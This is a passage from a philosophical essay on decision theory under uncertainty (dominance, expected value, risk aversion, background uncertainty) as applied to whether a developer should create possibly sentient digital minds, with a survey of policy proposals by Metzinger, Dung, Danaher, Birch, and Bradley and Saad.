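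This argument fails when the batch is large. A million copies that share one outcome would add about −2.7 million to the same series. That one decision would swamp the other hundred, which Zhao's conditions rule out. A cautious developer therefore has most reason to follow expected value in small pilot projects. For a population of millions that would all suffer if one theory were true, there may be no long run in which the losses average out.

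## Whether breaking dominance is a defect or an acceptable cost

A developer who stops using expected value to decide about a large batch of digital minds still needs some minimum standard for decision rules, and dominance is the usual candidate. But several of the rules described so far violate a dominance principle. Whether that disqualifies them depends on why dominance should be required, and the reasons differ for statewise and stochastic dominance.

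Choosing under uncertainty is hard because the developer has to weigh states against each other without knowing which is actual. If one option is better in every state, she doesn't have to weigh them. Russell argues that every point in favor of the worse option is then at least as strong a point in favor of the better one, so no way of trading off the states could reverse the ranking. According to Hong and Russell, we care about getting better outcomes when we rank uncertain options, so a rule should at least rank them correctly when we already know which will have the better outcome.

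This argument applies only when the same alternative is better in every state. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses Frank Jackson's case of a doctor with three drugs. The first will partly cure a patient's skin complaint. One of the other two will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor can't tell which. She should prescribe the first drug, although she is certain it isn't the best one. Prescribing it doesn't violate statewise dominance, because each of the other drugs is worse than the first in one of the two states.

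Stochastic dominance needs the further premise, which Russell calls Stochasticism, that options with the same probabilities of the same outcomes are equally good. Suppose one bet wins a scooter if a card drawn from a shuffled deck is red, and another wins it if the card is a club. The bet on red doesn't statewise dominate the bet on clubs, which does better if a club comes up. But it statewise dominates a bet on diamonds. If a bet on diamonds is exactly as good as a bet on clubs, the bet on red must be better than both.

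Tarsney defends this premise by arguing that anyone who cares which state produces a result should include that in the value of the result. He also argues that nobody could have a good reason to choose a stochastically dominated option, because the alternative is at least as likely to reach any given level of value. He knows of no widely discussed normative decision theory that violates the principle. That is some evidence for it, but the theories he mentions evaluate final outcomes, so their agreement is only weak evidence about rules that evaluate the difference an agent makes.

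### Exploitation by trades

A rule that violates statewise dominance by its own ranking of outcomes can lead to a certain loss in a single trade. In the earlier example of Simpson's paradox, average welfare was 2 or 10 under option A and 1 or 9 under option B, depending on the state, but the pooled-average rule ranked B higher. A developer who followed that rule would pay to exchange A for B, even though she knew B had the lower average in both states. Thinking ahead wouldn't protect her, because there is no later trade to anticipate.

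Exploiting a violation of stochastic dominance takes two trades. Here the figures are total welfare, and heads and tails are equally likely:

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Option X | 11 | 1 |
| Option Y | 0 | 10 |
| Option Z | 10 | 0 |

Suppose X stochastically dominates Y, but a developer prefers Y and pays a small fee to exchange X for it. If she considers Y and a third option, Z, equally good, a tiny bonus will persuade her to exchange Y for Z, even though Z is worse than X in both states. But if she rejects Stochasticism, she may prefer Y to Z and refuse the second trade. This exploitation argument therefore supports stochastic dominance only for people who already accept Stochasticism.

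Someone averse to making no difference can choose worse chances without being certain to end up worse off. Suppose there are two equally likely states. The world will be at 10 in the first and 0 in the second if she does nothing, at 20 and 10 if she chooses act A, and at 10 and 21 if she chooses act B. If she weights each gain by the square of its probability, she values A's difference at 10 and B's at 5.25. She would therefore give up 4 units in both states to have A, which leaves the world at 16 or 6 instead of 10 or 21. Her chance of reaching any given level of value is then never higher than under B, and for some levels it is lower, but she still comes out ahead in the first state.

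Views that satisfy dominance in finite cases can also be exploited. Buchak's rule can lead a developer to pay to bind her later self, and expected total welfare can lead her to pay for one fresh St. Petersburg game after another. In *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences*, Francis and Gustafsson (2025) note that money pumps (exploitative series of trades) also exist for people who can't compare some outcomes, though money-pump arguments against such preferences need more assumptions than those against cyclic preferences. Anyone who rejects a rule because it is exploitable should apply the same test to all these views.

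### When outcomes are incomparable

Stochasticism is more controversial when some outcomes are neither better nor worse than others, nor equally good. Francis and Gustafsson imagine someone with no overall preference between becoming a lawyer, which pays more, and becoming a poet, which is more fulfilling. An extra dollar doesn't give this person a preference.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| First gamble | Lawyer | Poet |
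| Second gamble | Poet and $1 | Lawyer and $1 |

The second gamble is better by stochastic dominance because it offers the same chances of the same careers with a dollar added. But whichever way the coin lands, the person won't prefer the second gamble's outcome to the first's. Some philosophers conclude that she doesn't have to prefer the second gamble in advance.

Francis and Gustafsson answer that we should look at the considerations behind the missing preference. The second gamble is more fulfilling on heads, and the first is more fulfilling by the same amount on tails, so fulfillment cancels out. The first gamble pays more on heads, but the second pays more on tails by a slightly larger amount. Together, these considerations support the second gamble. The same reasoning would help with Thomas's case of Eve, who has an even chance of existing under either act but would have a much better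 life under one of them. Whatever makes her existence hard to compare with her nonexistence applies equally to both acts, so we should prefer the act that would give her the better life.

This approach also counts against Negative Dominance, which conflicts with a range of neutral levels. Suppose a job offers either $160,000 and 35 days of vacation, or a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The certain package beats the toss by $10,000 and five days on average, so someone who values money and vacation linearly should prefer it. But she may prefer it to neither of the two packages in the toss.

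Sometimes a rule violates dominance only because dominance is badly defined. In one of Russell's examples, Inga wants good coffee and a calm place to write, and considers the two incomparable. One café offers both with probability 2/3 and is otherwise closed. The other offers both, coffee alone, or calm alone, with probability 1/3 each. For each possible outcome, the first café is at least as likely to give her something at least as good, so it dominates under the usual definition. Yet only the first café could leave her with neither, which may be much worse than getting just one. Russell's corrected definition also compares the chances of getting something at least as good as at least one member of a set of outcomes. Inga's chance of getting at least coffee or calm is 2/3 at the first café and 1 at the second, so neither café dominates, and it is not a defect in a rule to pick the second.

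### Tarsney's proposal

Tarsney proposes that an option is rationally permissible exactly when no alternative stochastically dominates it. This seems far too permissive, because stochastic dominance by itself doesn't even require saving 1,000 lives with probability 0.5 instead of 10 lives with probability 0.51.

But someone who cares about the total value in the world is also uncertain about everything her choice doesn't affect. Tarsney shows that this background uncertainty can make an option with higher expected value stochastically dominant.

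In the batch case, suppose total welfare elsewhere is most likely to be near zero, with probabilities that fall off exponentially in both directions. (This is a Laplace distribution, here with a scale of 50,000.) There is a 95 percent chance that the total lies between about −150,000 and +150,000, and it is independent of how the batch would turn out. The table gives the chance that overall welfare reaches various targets:

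| Target | Without the batch | With the batch |
|---|---|---|
| −100,000 | 0.9323 | 0.9330 |
| −50,000 | 0.8161 | 0.8179 |
| 0 | 0.5000 | 0.5091 |
| 50,000 | 0.1839 | 0.1895 |
| 100,000 | 0.0677 | 0.0697 |

Creating the batch gives a higher chance of reaching any given target, including those not listed. By the earlier reasoning, creation is dominant if a surplus of less than 10,000 over a target is never more than 1.5 times as likely as a shortfall of up to 10,000. With this background, such a surplus is at most about 1.22 times as likely. Creation would still be dominant with a scale as low as about 24,700, which gives a 95 percent range of roughly −74,000 to +74,000. For a million copies, the range would have to be a thousand times as wide.

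Tarsney's result affects the cautious developer who valued the shared batch at −2,700 by squaring probabilities. Buchak's rule respects stochastic dominance, so if the developer applies it to the whole world and has this much independent uncertainty about the rest of the world, she must rank creation higher. The result can therefore matter even to someone who doesn't accept Tarsney's proposal as a complete theory. It doesn't constrain someone who applies her caution only to the difference her choice makes.

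The result has four conditions:

- Background value is independent both of which option the agent chooses and of how that option turns out.
- Background value adds to the value of the option's own results.
- The background probabilities have large tails, meaning that they fall off no faster than exponentially.
- The background is spread widely enough compared with what is at stake.

A normal distribution fails the third condition, however wide it is. Far enough down its lower tail, a small surplus is more than 1.5 times as likely as a small shortfall, so creating the batch lowers the chance of reaching some extremely bad targets.

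Tarsney also shows that dominance and expected value can nearly agree. Suppose an act has a 0.5 chance of losing one life and a chance p of saving two. Its expected value is positive if p is above 0.25. If background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution whose 95 percent range is only 500 lives either way, acting is dominant once p is above about 0.2523. But if the act could save 2,000 lives instead of two, its expected value is positive once p exceeds 0.00025, while acting is dominant only above about 0.0030, a threshold twelve times as high.

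If the chance of success is small enough, a gamble that gives up a certain good isn't dominant, however large the prize. When the certain good is saving one life, the cutoff is roughly one divided by the width of the middle half of the background distribution, measured in lives. Tarsney considers a width of a billion lives conservative for the whole universe, which puts the cutoff at around one in a billion. With that much uncertainty, the dominance principle would let a developer save one life for certain rather than take a one-in-a-trillion chance of creating any number of happy minds, but it would also let her take the gamble.

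He gives several reasons to expect large tails. If the tails were thinner, then as the totals got larger, we would have to become ever more confident that the universe doesn't contain one more unit of suffering, even as our evidence got worse. The universe also has no known size limit. And if we are unsure which distribution is right, the combined distribution has tails as heavy as the heaviest among the candidates, so giving some credence to a large-tailed one is enough.

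It may still seem strange that distant galaxies could affect whether we should run a program here. Tarsney replies with the case of Methuselah, the only sentient being in his universe, who can choose 100 happy years for certain or a 0.1 chance of 1,500. Either choice seems permissible. But suppose a box will then add or subtract a random number of happy years, drawn from a very wide distribution. The safe option no longer guarantees him anything, and the gamble gives him a better chance of getting at least any given number of happy years, including 100. For a utilitarian, it makes no difference whether the uncertain years belong to Methuselah or to strangers in another galaxy.

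In *Infinite Ethics 101*, Sempere (2022) calls it absurd to leave the comparison between two options undefined whenever neither dominates, and would keep dominance as a backup for cases where expected values fail. Under Tarsney's rule, both options are permissible when neither dominates, but without enough suitable background uncertainty, this permits choices that almost everyone would consider terrible.

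### When the background depends on consciousness too

The independence condition is doubtful for digital minds, because if this batch suffers, similar programs elsewhere probably do too.

A small amount of dependence can remove dominance. Suppose that another laboratory runs 600 copies of a similar program, whose welfare matches that of the developer's batch in each state, and that the rest of the world is as uncertain as before. Creating the batch now lowers the chance of reaching −100,000 from about 0.9329 to 0.9328. This decrease at a single target means that creation isn't dominant, although its expected total is still +1,000. With 500 copies instead of 600, creation would have remained dominant.

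Wider independent uncertainty could restore dominance. In this model, the scale of the rest of the background must grow by about five units for each unit of welfare at stake in similar minds elsewhere. If the other laboratory ran a million copies, that scale would have to be about 49 million.

Tarsney's appeal to the size of the universe doesn't solve this problem. A larger universe may contain more digital minds, so its size multiplies the welfare that depends on the facts about consciousness, and extremely negative totals could come mainly from universes full of suffering digital minds. If the total were that negative, this batch would probably be bad too, so creating it would lower the chance of reaching targets in that range.

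The welfare of animals and other biological life may provide enough independent uncertainty for dominance to hold for a small batch. This would be much harder to rely on in a world where digital minds greatly outnumber everyone else. Where dominance fails, Tarsney's theory permits both creating the batch and declining to, so a cautious developer still doesn't know which to choose.

### Reasons to accept a violation

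Some people would accept a violation of dominance because they care about the difference they make, although Greaves and colleagues argue that this concern isn't pure benevolence. A developer could defend focusing on her own contribution as a practical guide, since she knows more about her program than about the whole world. But if that is her reason, she should drop the guide when she can see it leads to a prospect with worse chances at every level.

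The developer could also say that her contribution matters for its own sake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a description of an outcome can include the act and the agent's identity and motives. If her contribution is part of the outcome, a world at 10 that she raised from 0 differs from a world at 10 that she left alone. She then no longer violates dominance by her own ranking, but she has to hold that two worlds can differ in value even if everyone in them is equally well off. That view is hard to defend as concern for the minds she might create.

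Others would accept a violation for the sake of fair chances, as in Diamond's coin toss. Redescribing the outcome to include fairness is more natural here, since a person who loses a fair toss has been treated differently from one who never had a chance. Dominance still rules out some choices after the redescription, so the objection that it becomes empty is only partly right. In the version where tossing the coin damages the good, the winner loses 0.1 units of utility. Once fairness counts as part of the outcome, someone can toss the coin without violating dominance if they think a fair chance is worth more than 0.1, but not if they think it is worth less. People who redescribe the outcome must therefore say how much fairness is worth and keep to that figure once they know who won.

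A third reason to accept violations of dominance is that, when numbers are unbounded, the impossibility theorems force us to give up some attractive principle, and it could be dominance. Hong and Russell mention views by Frank Arntzenius and Nick Bostrom that violate statewise dominance in infinite cases, but consider the violations devastating for those views.

Giving up Stochasticism is a less drastic option. Luc Lauwers and Peter Vallentyne describe two St. Petersburg games, arranged so that each pays its minimum of 2 exactly when the other pays more. A third game, slightly better than an ordinary St. Petersburg game, stochastically dominates each of them. But the average of the first two games' payoffs is higher than the third game's payoff in every state. This seems to count against Stochasticism, since we might expect that the average of two prospects can't be better than both. Tarsney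 replies that averaging does improve them, because the result pays 3, 5, 9 and so on, with the same probabilities as the original payoffs of 2, 4, 8 and so on. If he is right, the example is no objection to Stochasticism, though Russell's proof still shows that keeping it has a drawback when distant populations are supposed to be irrelevant.

Dominance can also rank some options that expected value can't, which makes it an odd principle to give up first. For example, a game that pays 3, 5, 9 and so on has the same infinite expected value as the ordinary St. Petersburg game, which pays 2, 4, 8 and so on, but stochastically dominates it.

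### Three kinds of violation

How much a violation of dominance counts against a rule depends on whose ranking of outcomes it contradicts and whether it arises only with infinite or unbounded prospects.

| The rule violates dominance... | Example | What this shows |
|---|---|---|
| By a ranking the agent doesn't hold | An averager declines to add lives at +10 when existing people are at +20 | A disagreement about which outcomes are better |
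| By the agent's own ranking | The pooled-average rule chooses a lower average in every state | The rule fails to promote what the agent values |
| Only with infinite or unbounded prospects | Expected total welfare recommends endlessly paying for a fresh St. Petersburg game | The rule needs limits or a supplement |

An averager who declines to add good lives isn't being inconsistent if the choice breaks dominance only under a ranking they don't hold. A critic has to show that average welfare is the wrong way to rank outcomes. The critic can do that without appealing to uncertainty, because averaging can count adding a life of suffering as an improvement.

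The expected-average rule also violates individual dominance. In P's case, following it meant choosing the prospect that was worse for the only person affected, though the choice was consistent with the rule's ranking by average welfare. I think the best objection to averaging under uncertainty is that this ranking no longer reflects the interests of the people it is supposed to be about. But that is a moral objection, and an averager can reject it without being exploitable by her own standards.

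If there are finitely many possible outcomes and the agent ranks one option's outcome below another's in every state, a rule that favors the worse option is defective, because the agent gains nothing she cares about in return. This is a reason to replace the decision rule, but not necessarily the ranking of outcomes. An averager, for example, can switch from the pooled average to the expected average, though she then has to answer the complaint about P.

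Some rules, such as judging a batch by its worst state or rounding small probabilities down to zero, merely treat a dominated option as equal to the one that dominates it. These rules are easier to repair because the developer can break ties using the states they ignore, though she may still refuse to make a trivial sacrifice to prevent enormous but unlikely suffering.

If an option is stochastically but not statewise dominated, the verdict also depends on whether one accepts Stochasticism. A developer who cares only about how the world turns out has no reason to reject it in a finite case like the batch, so violating stochastic dominance is a defect for her. We can test whether she cares about something else by asking whether a world that ends up at 10 is better if she improved it than if she left it alone. If she says no, she should stop being risk-averse about her own contribution, but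 if she says yes, the dispute is about what she values.

Some rules violate dominance only when prospects are infinite or unbounded. Such a violation counts against a rule meant to cover every possible case, but it doesn't show that the rule gives bad advice about a batch of 1,000 copies. It matters more for a decision that could start an unlimited expansion of digital minds. Even then, a fair assessment has to compare the rule with its rivals, since avoiding the violation might require giving up separability or concern for each individual's prospects. The theorems don't justify a violation in the batch case, because expected total welfare satisfies both statewise and individual stochastic dominance when there are finitely many possible outcomes. A rule that breaks either one there needs a separate justification.

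## Proposals on whether to create digital minds, 2021 to 2026

Few practical proposals about digital minds include an aggregation rule or a decision rule. But every proposal depends on assumptions about whose welfare counts and how to treat a chance of disaster, and we can often find these assumptions by applying the proposal to the batch case. The result usually depends largely on whether we count the good life a digital mind would have as a reason to create it.

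### A ban until 2050

In 2021 the philosopher Thomas Metzinger called for a global ban until 2050 on research that "directly aims at or indirectly and knowingly risks" creating artificial consciousness. Birch (2024) explains in *The Edge of Sentience* that Metzinger feared a "suffering explosion", in which people create vast numbers of suffering minds, perhaps without noticing. Birch compares this to the intensive farming of fast-growing chickens, which would have been much easier to prevent in the 1950s than it is to undo now.

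Metzinger calls the risks "incalculable", so he isn't calculating expected welfare. His conclusion follows if we judge creation by the worst that could plausibly happen, or if we count only suffering. On either assumption, the developer shouldn't create the batch. If good lives count too and she maximizes expected total welfare, the ban prevents an expected gain of 1,000 units.

Birch's main worry is the ban's scope. The word "knowingly" exempts researchers who don't believe they are taking a risk, as if the law excused drunk drivers who believed they were driving safely. A ban on work that current theories link to sentience would cover neuron-by-neuron copies of animal nervous systems and very simple programs built to fit a theory of consciousness. It would miss large language models, and a ban extended to include them would cover almost the whole AI industry.

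He still wants people to debate the ban, and thinks some kind of moratorium is probably the safest way to remove the risk. But he considers a precaution proportionate only if every less harmful option would do too little. Among the things a ban would sacrifice, he lists commercial and scientific benefits, and perhaps the chance to replace laboratory animals with emulations, but not the happiness of the new minds.

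### Minds we could read

Dung (2023), in *How to deal with risks of AI suffering*, discusses a different plan, proposed in 2022 by the philosophers Bradford Saad and Adam Bradley, to shift AI research from machine learning to whole-brain emulation, meaning software that reproduces how a brain functions. They argue that if we could turn a human brain into the emulation step by step without changing how it functions, the emulation would have the same experiences as the brain when it was in the same functional states. We could then use what we know about human brains to identify the states in which an emulation would suffer, and keep it out of them.

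If this worked, it would remove the bad column from the batch case. Creating the batch would then statewise dominate creating none in terms of total welfare, however cautious the developer was. Because the plan tries to remove the uncertainty, it needs no rule for weighing good outcomes against bad ones.

Dung objects that nearly all commercially relevant AI research is unrelated to emulation, so redirecting it would be only slightly more feasible than stopping it. Being able to detect suffering wouldn't guarantee good treatment either, since people have kept slaves and run factory farms while knowing that this caused suffering.

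### Weighting interests by probability

Dung proposes weighting an AI system's interests by the probability that it is sentient. If the probability is 0.5, its suffering counts half as much as the same suffering in a being that is certainly sentient. He prefers this to assuming that systems of uncertain sentience feel nothing, which could permit enormous suffering, or that they all feel, which could prohibit much useful research. He also rejects leaving the question to future science, because taking no precautions in the meantime means treating the systems as insentient in practice.

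A panel made up mostly of scientists would discuss particular kinds of AI system and estimate the probabilities. Its members would explain what their estimates rest on, so that others could correct for mistakes such as overestimating a system's general intelligence. Dung wants the best available guess, because people have to act on some guess anyway, but he doesn't claim that the panel would produce scientific knowledge.

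The method ranks all the options, so if stopping AI research ranked first but proved infeasible, we could move to the next option. It is a form of expected value reasoning, and Dung sets aside the objection that tiny probabilities of vast suffering could dominate the calculation.

For the batch case, the developer also needs to know how likely a sentient copy is to have a bad life. Even then, it is unclear whether Dung's criteria favor creating the batch. He ranks actions by how much expected AI suffering they prevent, and by that measure creating the batch is 2,000 units worse than creating none. But he also wants an approach that does well by roughly utilitarian standards and preserves the chance of very good outcomes. If those outcomes include happy digital lives, creating the batch is 1,000 units better than creating none. His example of a good outcome is greater human well-being, which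 leaves open whether happy digital lives count.

### Two ways to misjudge moral status

Dung thinks it is worse to overlook a sentient machine than to protect one that isn't sentient. Danaher, in *Moral Uncertainty and Our Relationships with Unknown Minds*, suggests the reverse may be true. His rule is to minimize expected moral costs, which include the time and resources that protecting machines takes from others.

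Danaher's main evidence is a study in which Joshua Rottman and colleagues asked about 1,000 US residents to place people, animals and parts of nature in circles of moral concern. A third of respondents put animals or nature ahead of stigmatized groups of people, and those who cared more about nature didn't show more concern overall. Danaher warns that the sample wasn't representative and that other researchers need to repeat the study. The study also didn't ask about AI, so it only weakly supports a general policy.

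Which mistake is worse depends on how much protecting digital minds would harm existing people. If the batch is already running, a safeguard that made any bad lives neutral would prevent 2,000 units of suffering in expectation. It would be worth having if it reduced existing people's welfare by 1,500 units, but not if it reduced it by 2,500.

Danaher points out that animals exist whatever we think of their moral status, whereas we can choose not to make artificial beings whose status is in dispute. If we don't make them, nobody can wrongly exclude them. He mentions Joanna Bryson, a critic of AI rights who thinks developers should keep AI systems as tools. Danaher doubts that anyone can prevent disputed cases altogether, because some people are strongly tempted to create them, but he thinks even reducing their number would help.

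This step assumes that nothing is morally lost if good lives never begin. On that assumption, a developer who minimizes moral losses will never create the batch, however unlikely the bad lives are. The asymmetry's argument from dominance has the same result. Danaher insists on counting benefits as well as losses, but the benefits he considers when discussing moral status are saved resources and greater compassion, and neither is a benefit to the beings that are never created.

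### Licenses and citizens' panels

Birch would let the research continue under license. He calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence shows a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to design precautions. This is a threshold, unlike Dung's discount. In 2024 he thought no AI system had reached it, though he considered language models a priority for investigation.

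Birch proposes that companies should need a license if they are trying to create sentience candidates or if their work carries even a small risk of doing so. They would have to follow a code of practice, which might require them to justify the work to an independent panel and publish any behavior in their systems that would count as a sign of sentience in an animal. Birch also wants regulation to stay ahead of the technology, because the first candidate might appear suddenly.

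Under Birch's framework, panels of citizens would decide which precautions were proportionate. They would ask whether each was permissible in principle, adequate, no more burdensome than necessary, and consistent with other policies. Birch therefore leaves the attitude to risk and the weighing of welfare partly to the public, and two panels could reach opposite verdicts on the batch. His framework includes a duty not to cause gratuitous suffering but no matching duty to create happiness, so it is closer to the asymmetry than to the total view.

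Dung gives a reason to doubt that a panel's approval would be enough. People can justify many collective decisions by pointing out that those affected had a say, but digital minds that don't exist yet can't take part, so a human vote can't make their suffering legitimate. Dung therefore asks his panel only for probabilities. Birch's panels would still be a useful check on companies, which now make these decisions in private.

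### Wrongs that happiness doesn't offset

The proposals so far mostly concern suffering. Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, argue that there are many other ways to wrong a digital mind, and that making it safe for humans would probably involve several of them. They imagine Emma, a whole-brain emulation, which is the kind of digital mind they had earlier recommended as more transparent. A company deletes early versions of her, erases her memories, and makes her afraid whenever she has unwanted thoughts. It also tricks her into believing she has escaped, because it needs to know how she would behave if she had.

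They conclude that there is a strong presumption against creating AI systems that merit moral consideration and aligning them (giving them goals that fit human values), and that developers should resolve the ethical problems first.

The company could reply that Emma's life is good overall, and that without the training she would never have existed. Bradley and Saad answer that companies are unlikely to pay for enough happiness to make up for the harm, just as most people buy cheap meat from animals that suffered. Doing someone a favor also doesn't excuse punching her. Even if happiness could compensate Emma, it couldn't compensate the earlier versions that the company deleted, because benefiting one individual doesn't make up for harming another.

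That last answer conflicts with both the total and average views, because they let one subject's gain outweigh another's loss. It also counts against the mixture of 300 good and 200 bad lives that Thomas's principles treat as equivalent to the original batch.

When Emma's moral status is uncertain, Bradley and Saad appeal to expected harm, though they don't treat it as decisive. They think it would be unreasonable to assign less than a 1 percent probability to her having interests comparable to a human's. The last stage of the company's testing takes about 10 billion subjective years across many copies of her, so even a 1 percent probability means an expected 100 million subjective years of mistreatment. We wouldn't let an airline or a drinks company impose risks nearly that high.

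The presumption isn't absolute. A company might say that if it didn't create digital minds, a less scrupulous rival would do so first. Bradley and Saad reply that companies create the race they fear by reasoning this way, although they admit that this may not refute the excuse. Their argument is much stronger against the way a company would probably produce such a batch than against the batch as the table describes it, where nobody deceives or confines the copies.

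### Prevention in degrees

In *Does preventive digital minds governance require a ban* (2026), Saad argues that prevention can be partial, as it is with crime and disease. A government could restrict one kind of digital mind, in one country, for a limited time, and still spare many minds from mistreatment. He says many people he talks to dismiss prevention because they think it requires a ban, perhaps a universal one, which they consider unachievable.

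Saad thinks nobody should create digital minds before learning what decent treatment would require and committing to respect them as more than tools. If happiness doesn't offset wrongs, as he and Bradley argued, there is reason to hold back even when the digital minds' lives would be pleasant on balance. Saad also gives a political reason for trying to prevent their creation. People who worry mainly about humans might support prevention, whereas campaigning only for digital minds' rights could provoke fierce opposition.

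Saad's method is to steer AI development away from features that make moral status more likely, such as embodiment, continual learning and certain kinds of recurrent processing. He argues that competition won't necessarily force companies to adopt whatever works best, because developers explore only a small part of the possible designs and early choices are hard to reverse. Some features may also have harmless substitutes. For example, an external memory might serve many of the functions of continual learning. He also cites a remark by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that very large advances may not depend on continual learning.

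Governments could require evaluations before release, with stricter tests and licenses for systems that show more of these features. They could also tax such systems according to their probability of having moral status, the scale of their use and the harm they might suffer. Saad acknowledges that such policies were well outside mainstream politics when he wrote, and that he knew of no investment in training methods that would prevent these features. He also warns that companies might learn to hide the features instead of avoiding them, which would make mistreatment harder to detect.

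Whether the developer owes a tax or receives a subsidy depends on whether the government counts good lives. In the batch case, the expected harm is 2,000 units, so the tax is 2 units per copy. If the government also credited the developer for the expected 3,000 units of good lives, it would owe her a subsidy of 1 unit per copy. Counting good lives also matters when judging a design change. Suppose a change cut the chance that the copies are welfare subjects from 0.5 to 0.05 but kept the same ratio of good to bad lives. Expected suffering would fall from 2,000 to 200 units, but expected total welfare would also fall, from 1,000 to 100.

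On the total view, preventing the creation of digital minds could be a serious loss. Shulman and Bostrom described minds that might be much happier than humans and cheap to copy by the million. Bradley and Saad can reply that such numbers don't justify wronging anyone, but this doesn't show that a world without happy digital minds is as good as a world with them.

### Changing the assumptions

The table gives the change in value from creating the batch instead of creating none. The calculation for the average assumes that 1,000 people already exist at +4. The right-hand column counts good lives as zero, so it measures only suffering. Risk aversion again means squaring the probabilities.

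| | Good and bad lives count | Only bad lives count |
|---|---|---|
| Total welfare, shared fate, risk-neutral | +1,000 | −2,000 |
| Average instead of total | −0.5 | −1 |
| Independent fates instead of shared | +1,000 | −2,000 |
| Risk aversion, shared fate | −2,700 | −3,600 |
| Risk aversion, independent fates | about +875 | about −2,070 |

Every figure on the right is negative, so Metzinger's ban (if its point is to prevent suffering), Danaher's advice not to create disputed minds, and Saad's tax on expected harm still hold under all three changes. The exception is a very unhappy world. If the existing people were at −20, creating the batch would raise the average to −16, because the new lives, though bad, would be less bad than theirs. This exception is a problem for averaging more than for the proposals.

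If Metzinger's ban is meant to avoid catastrophe, independent fates weaken it, because they make a severe loss practically impossible.

Dung's method belongs in the right-hand column if it ranks options by suffering alone. If it counts all welfare, it belongs in the left-hand column, where creation remains better with independent fates. Creating none is better there under averaging, and also under risk aversion when the copies share a fate. Creating readable minds under Saad and Bradley's earlier plan remains better than creating none with independent fates and under risk aversion, because the plan leaves no bad lives to be cautious about. Under averaging, creating none is better if existing people's welfare is above +10.

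The presumption against creating minds like Emma concerns what a company does to each individual, so it doesn't depend on either column. It still holds under averaging and risk aversion, and independent fates strengthen it by making it almost certain that somebody suffers. Any of the three changes could alter the verdict of Birch's panels, because the members would have to decide how much each change mattered.

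### Waiting for information

Several of these proposals recommend delay, which is different from never creating digital minds. Suppose the developer could learn which column of the batch case was true before choosing. She would run the copies only if their lives would be good, for an expected total of 0.3 × 10,000, or 3,000. Creating them now has an expected total of 1,000, and never creating them has a total of 0. Waiting is the best option as long as the delay reduces its expected total by less than 2,000 units.

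If she will learn only whether the copies are welfare subjects, the information has no value to her, because her expected total before she finds out is still 1,000. If they are welfare subjects, their expected total is 2,000 and she creates them. If they aren't, her choice makes no difference. The whole gain comes from learning whether the lives would be good or bad, so a moratorium that produced only a better theory of consciousness wouldn't provide it.

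A risk-averse developer who squares the probabilities also gains from full information. Creating the batch only if it would be good is worth 900 to her, compared with −2,700 for creating it now. For an averager in a world at +4, full information would raise the expected average to 4.9. In a world at +20, she wouldn't create even the good batch, so the information wouldn't help her. It wouldn't help someone who counts only suffering either. She would have no reason to end a ban unless the minds could later bring some other benefit, such as useful work.

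Waiting is also worse if good lives are lost and not just postponed. Suppose each batch lives for a year and the developer could run one every year. A pause from 2026 to 2050 would lose 24 batches with an expected total of 1,000 each. If research during the pause settles the question, each later batch is worth 3,000, and the extra value makes up for the lost batches after 12 more years. If research has only a 0.1 chance of settling it, and she otherwise learns nothing, making up for them takes 120 years.

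The chance of finding out whether AI systems are conscious may be low. Dung expects little progress soon because theories of consciousness conflict and are too vague to apply to machines, and because developers can build systems that pass a test without having what it was meant to detect. Some philosophers also think that consciousness depends on what a system is made of, and no behavioral experiment could refute them. Birch hopes that better ways of examining the inner workings of AI systems will help, but doubts that anyone will ever have a definitive test.

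Testing a single copy first could be faster than a pause. Bradley and Saad would probably object, since they think it is wrong to create versions of Emma just to test her alignment. A developer who creates the whole batch and then discovers her mistake cannot simply undo it. On Bradley and Saad's account, deleting the copies could be another wrong, unless their lives were so bad that continuing them would be worse.

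The calculation also assumes that everyone waits. Dung considers a general halt to AI research infeasible for now, given the competition between the United States and China. A developer who waits alone prevents none of the bad lives if a rival would run the same 1,000 copies anyway. If the rival would run only 400, she still spares the other 600 the risk of a bad life.
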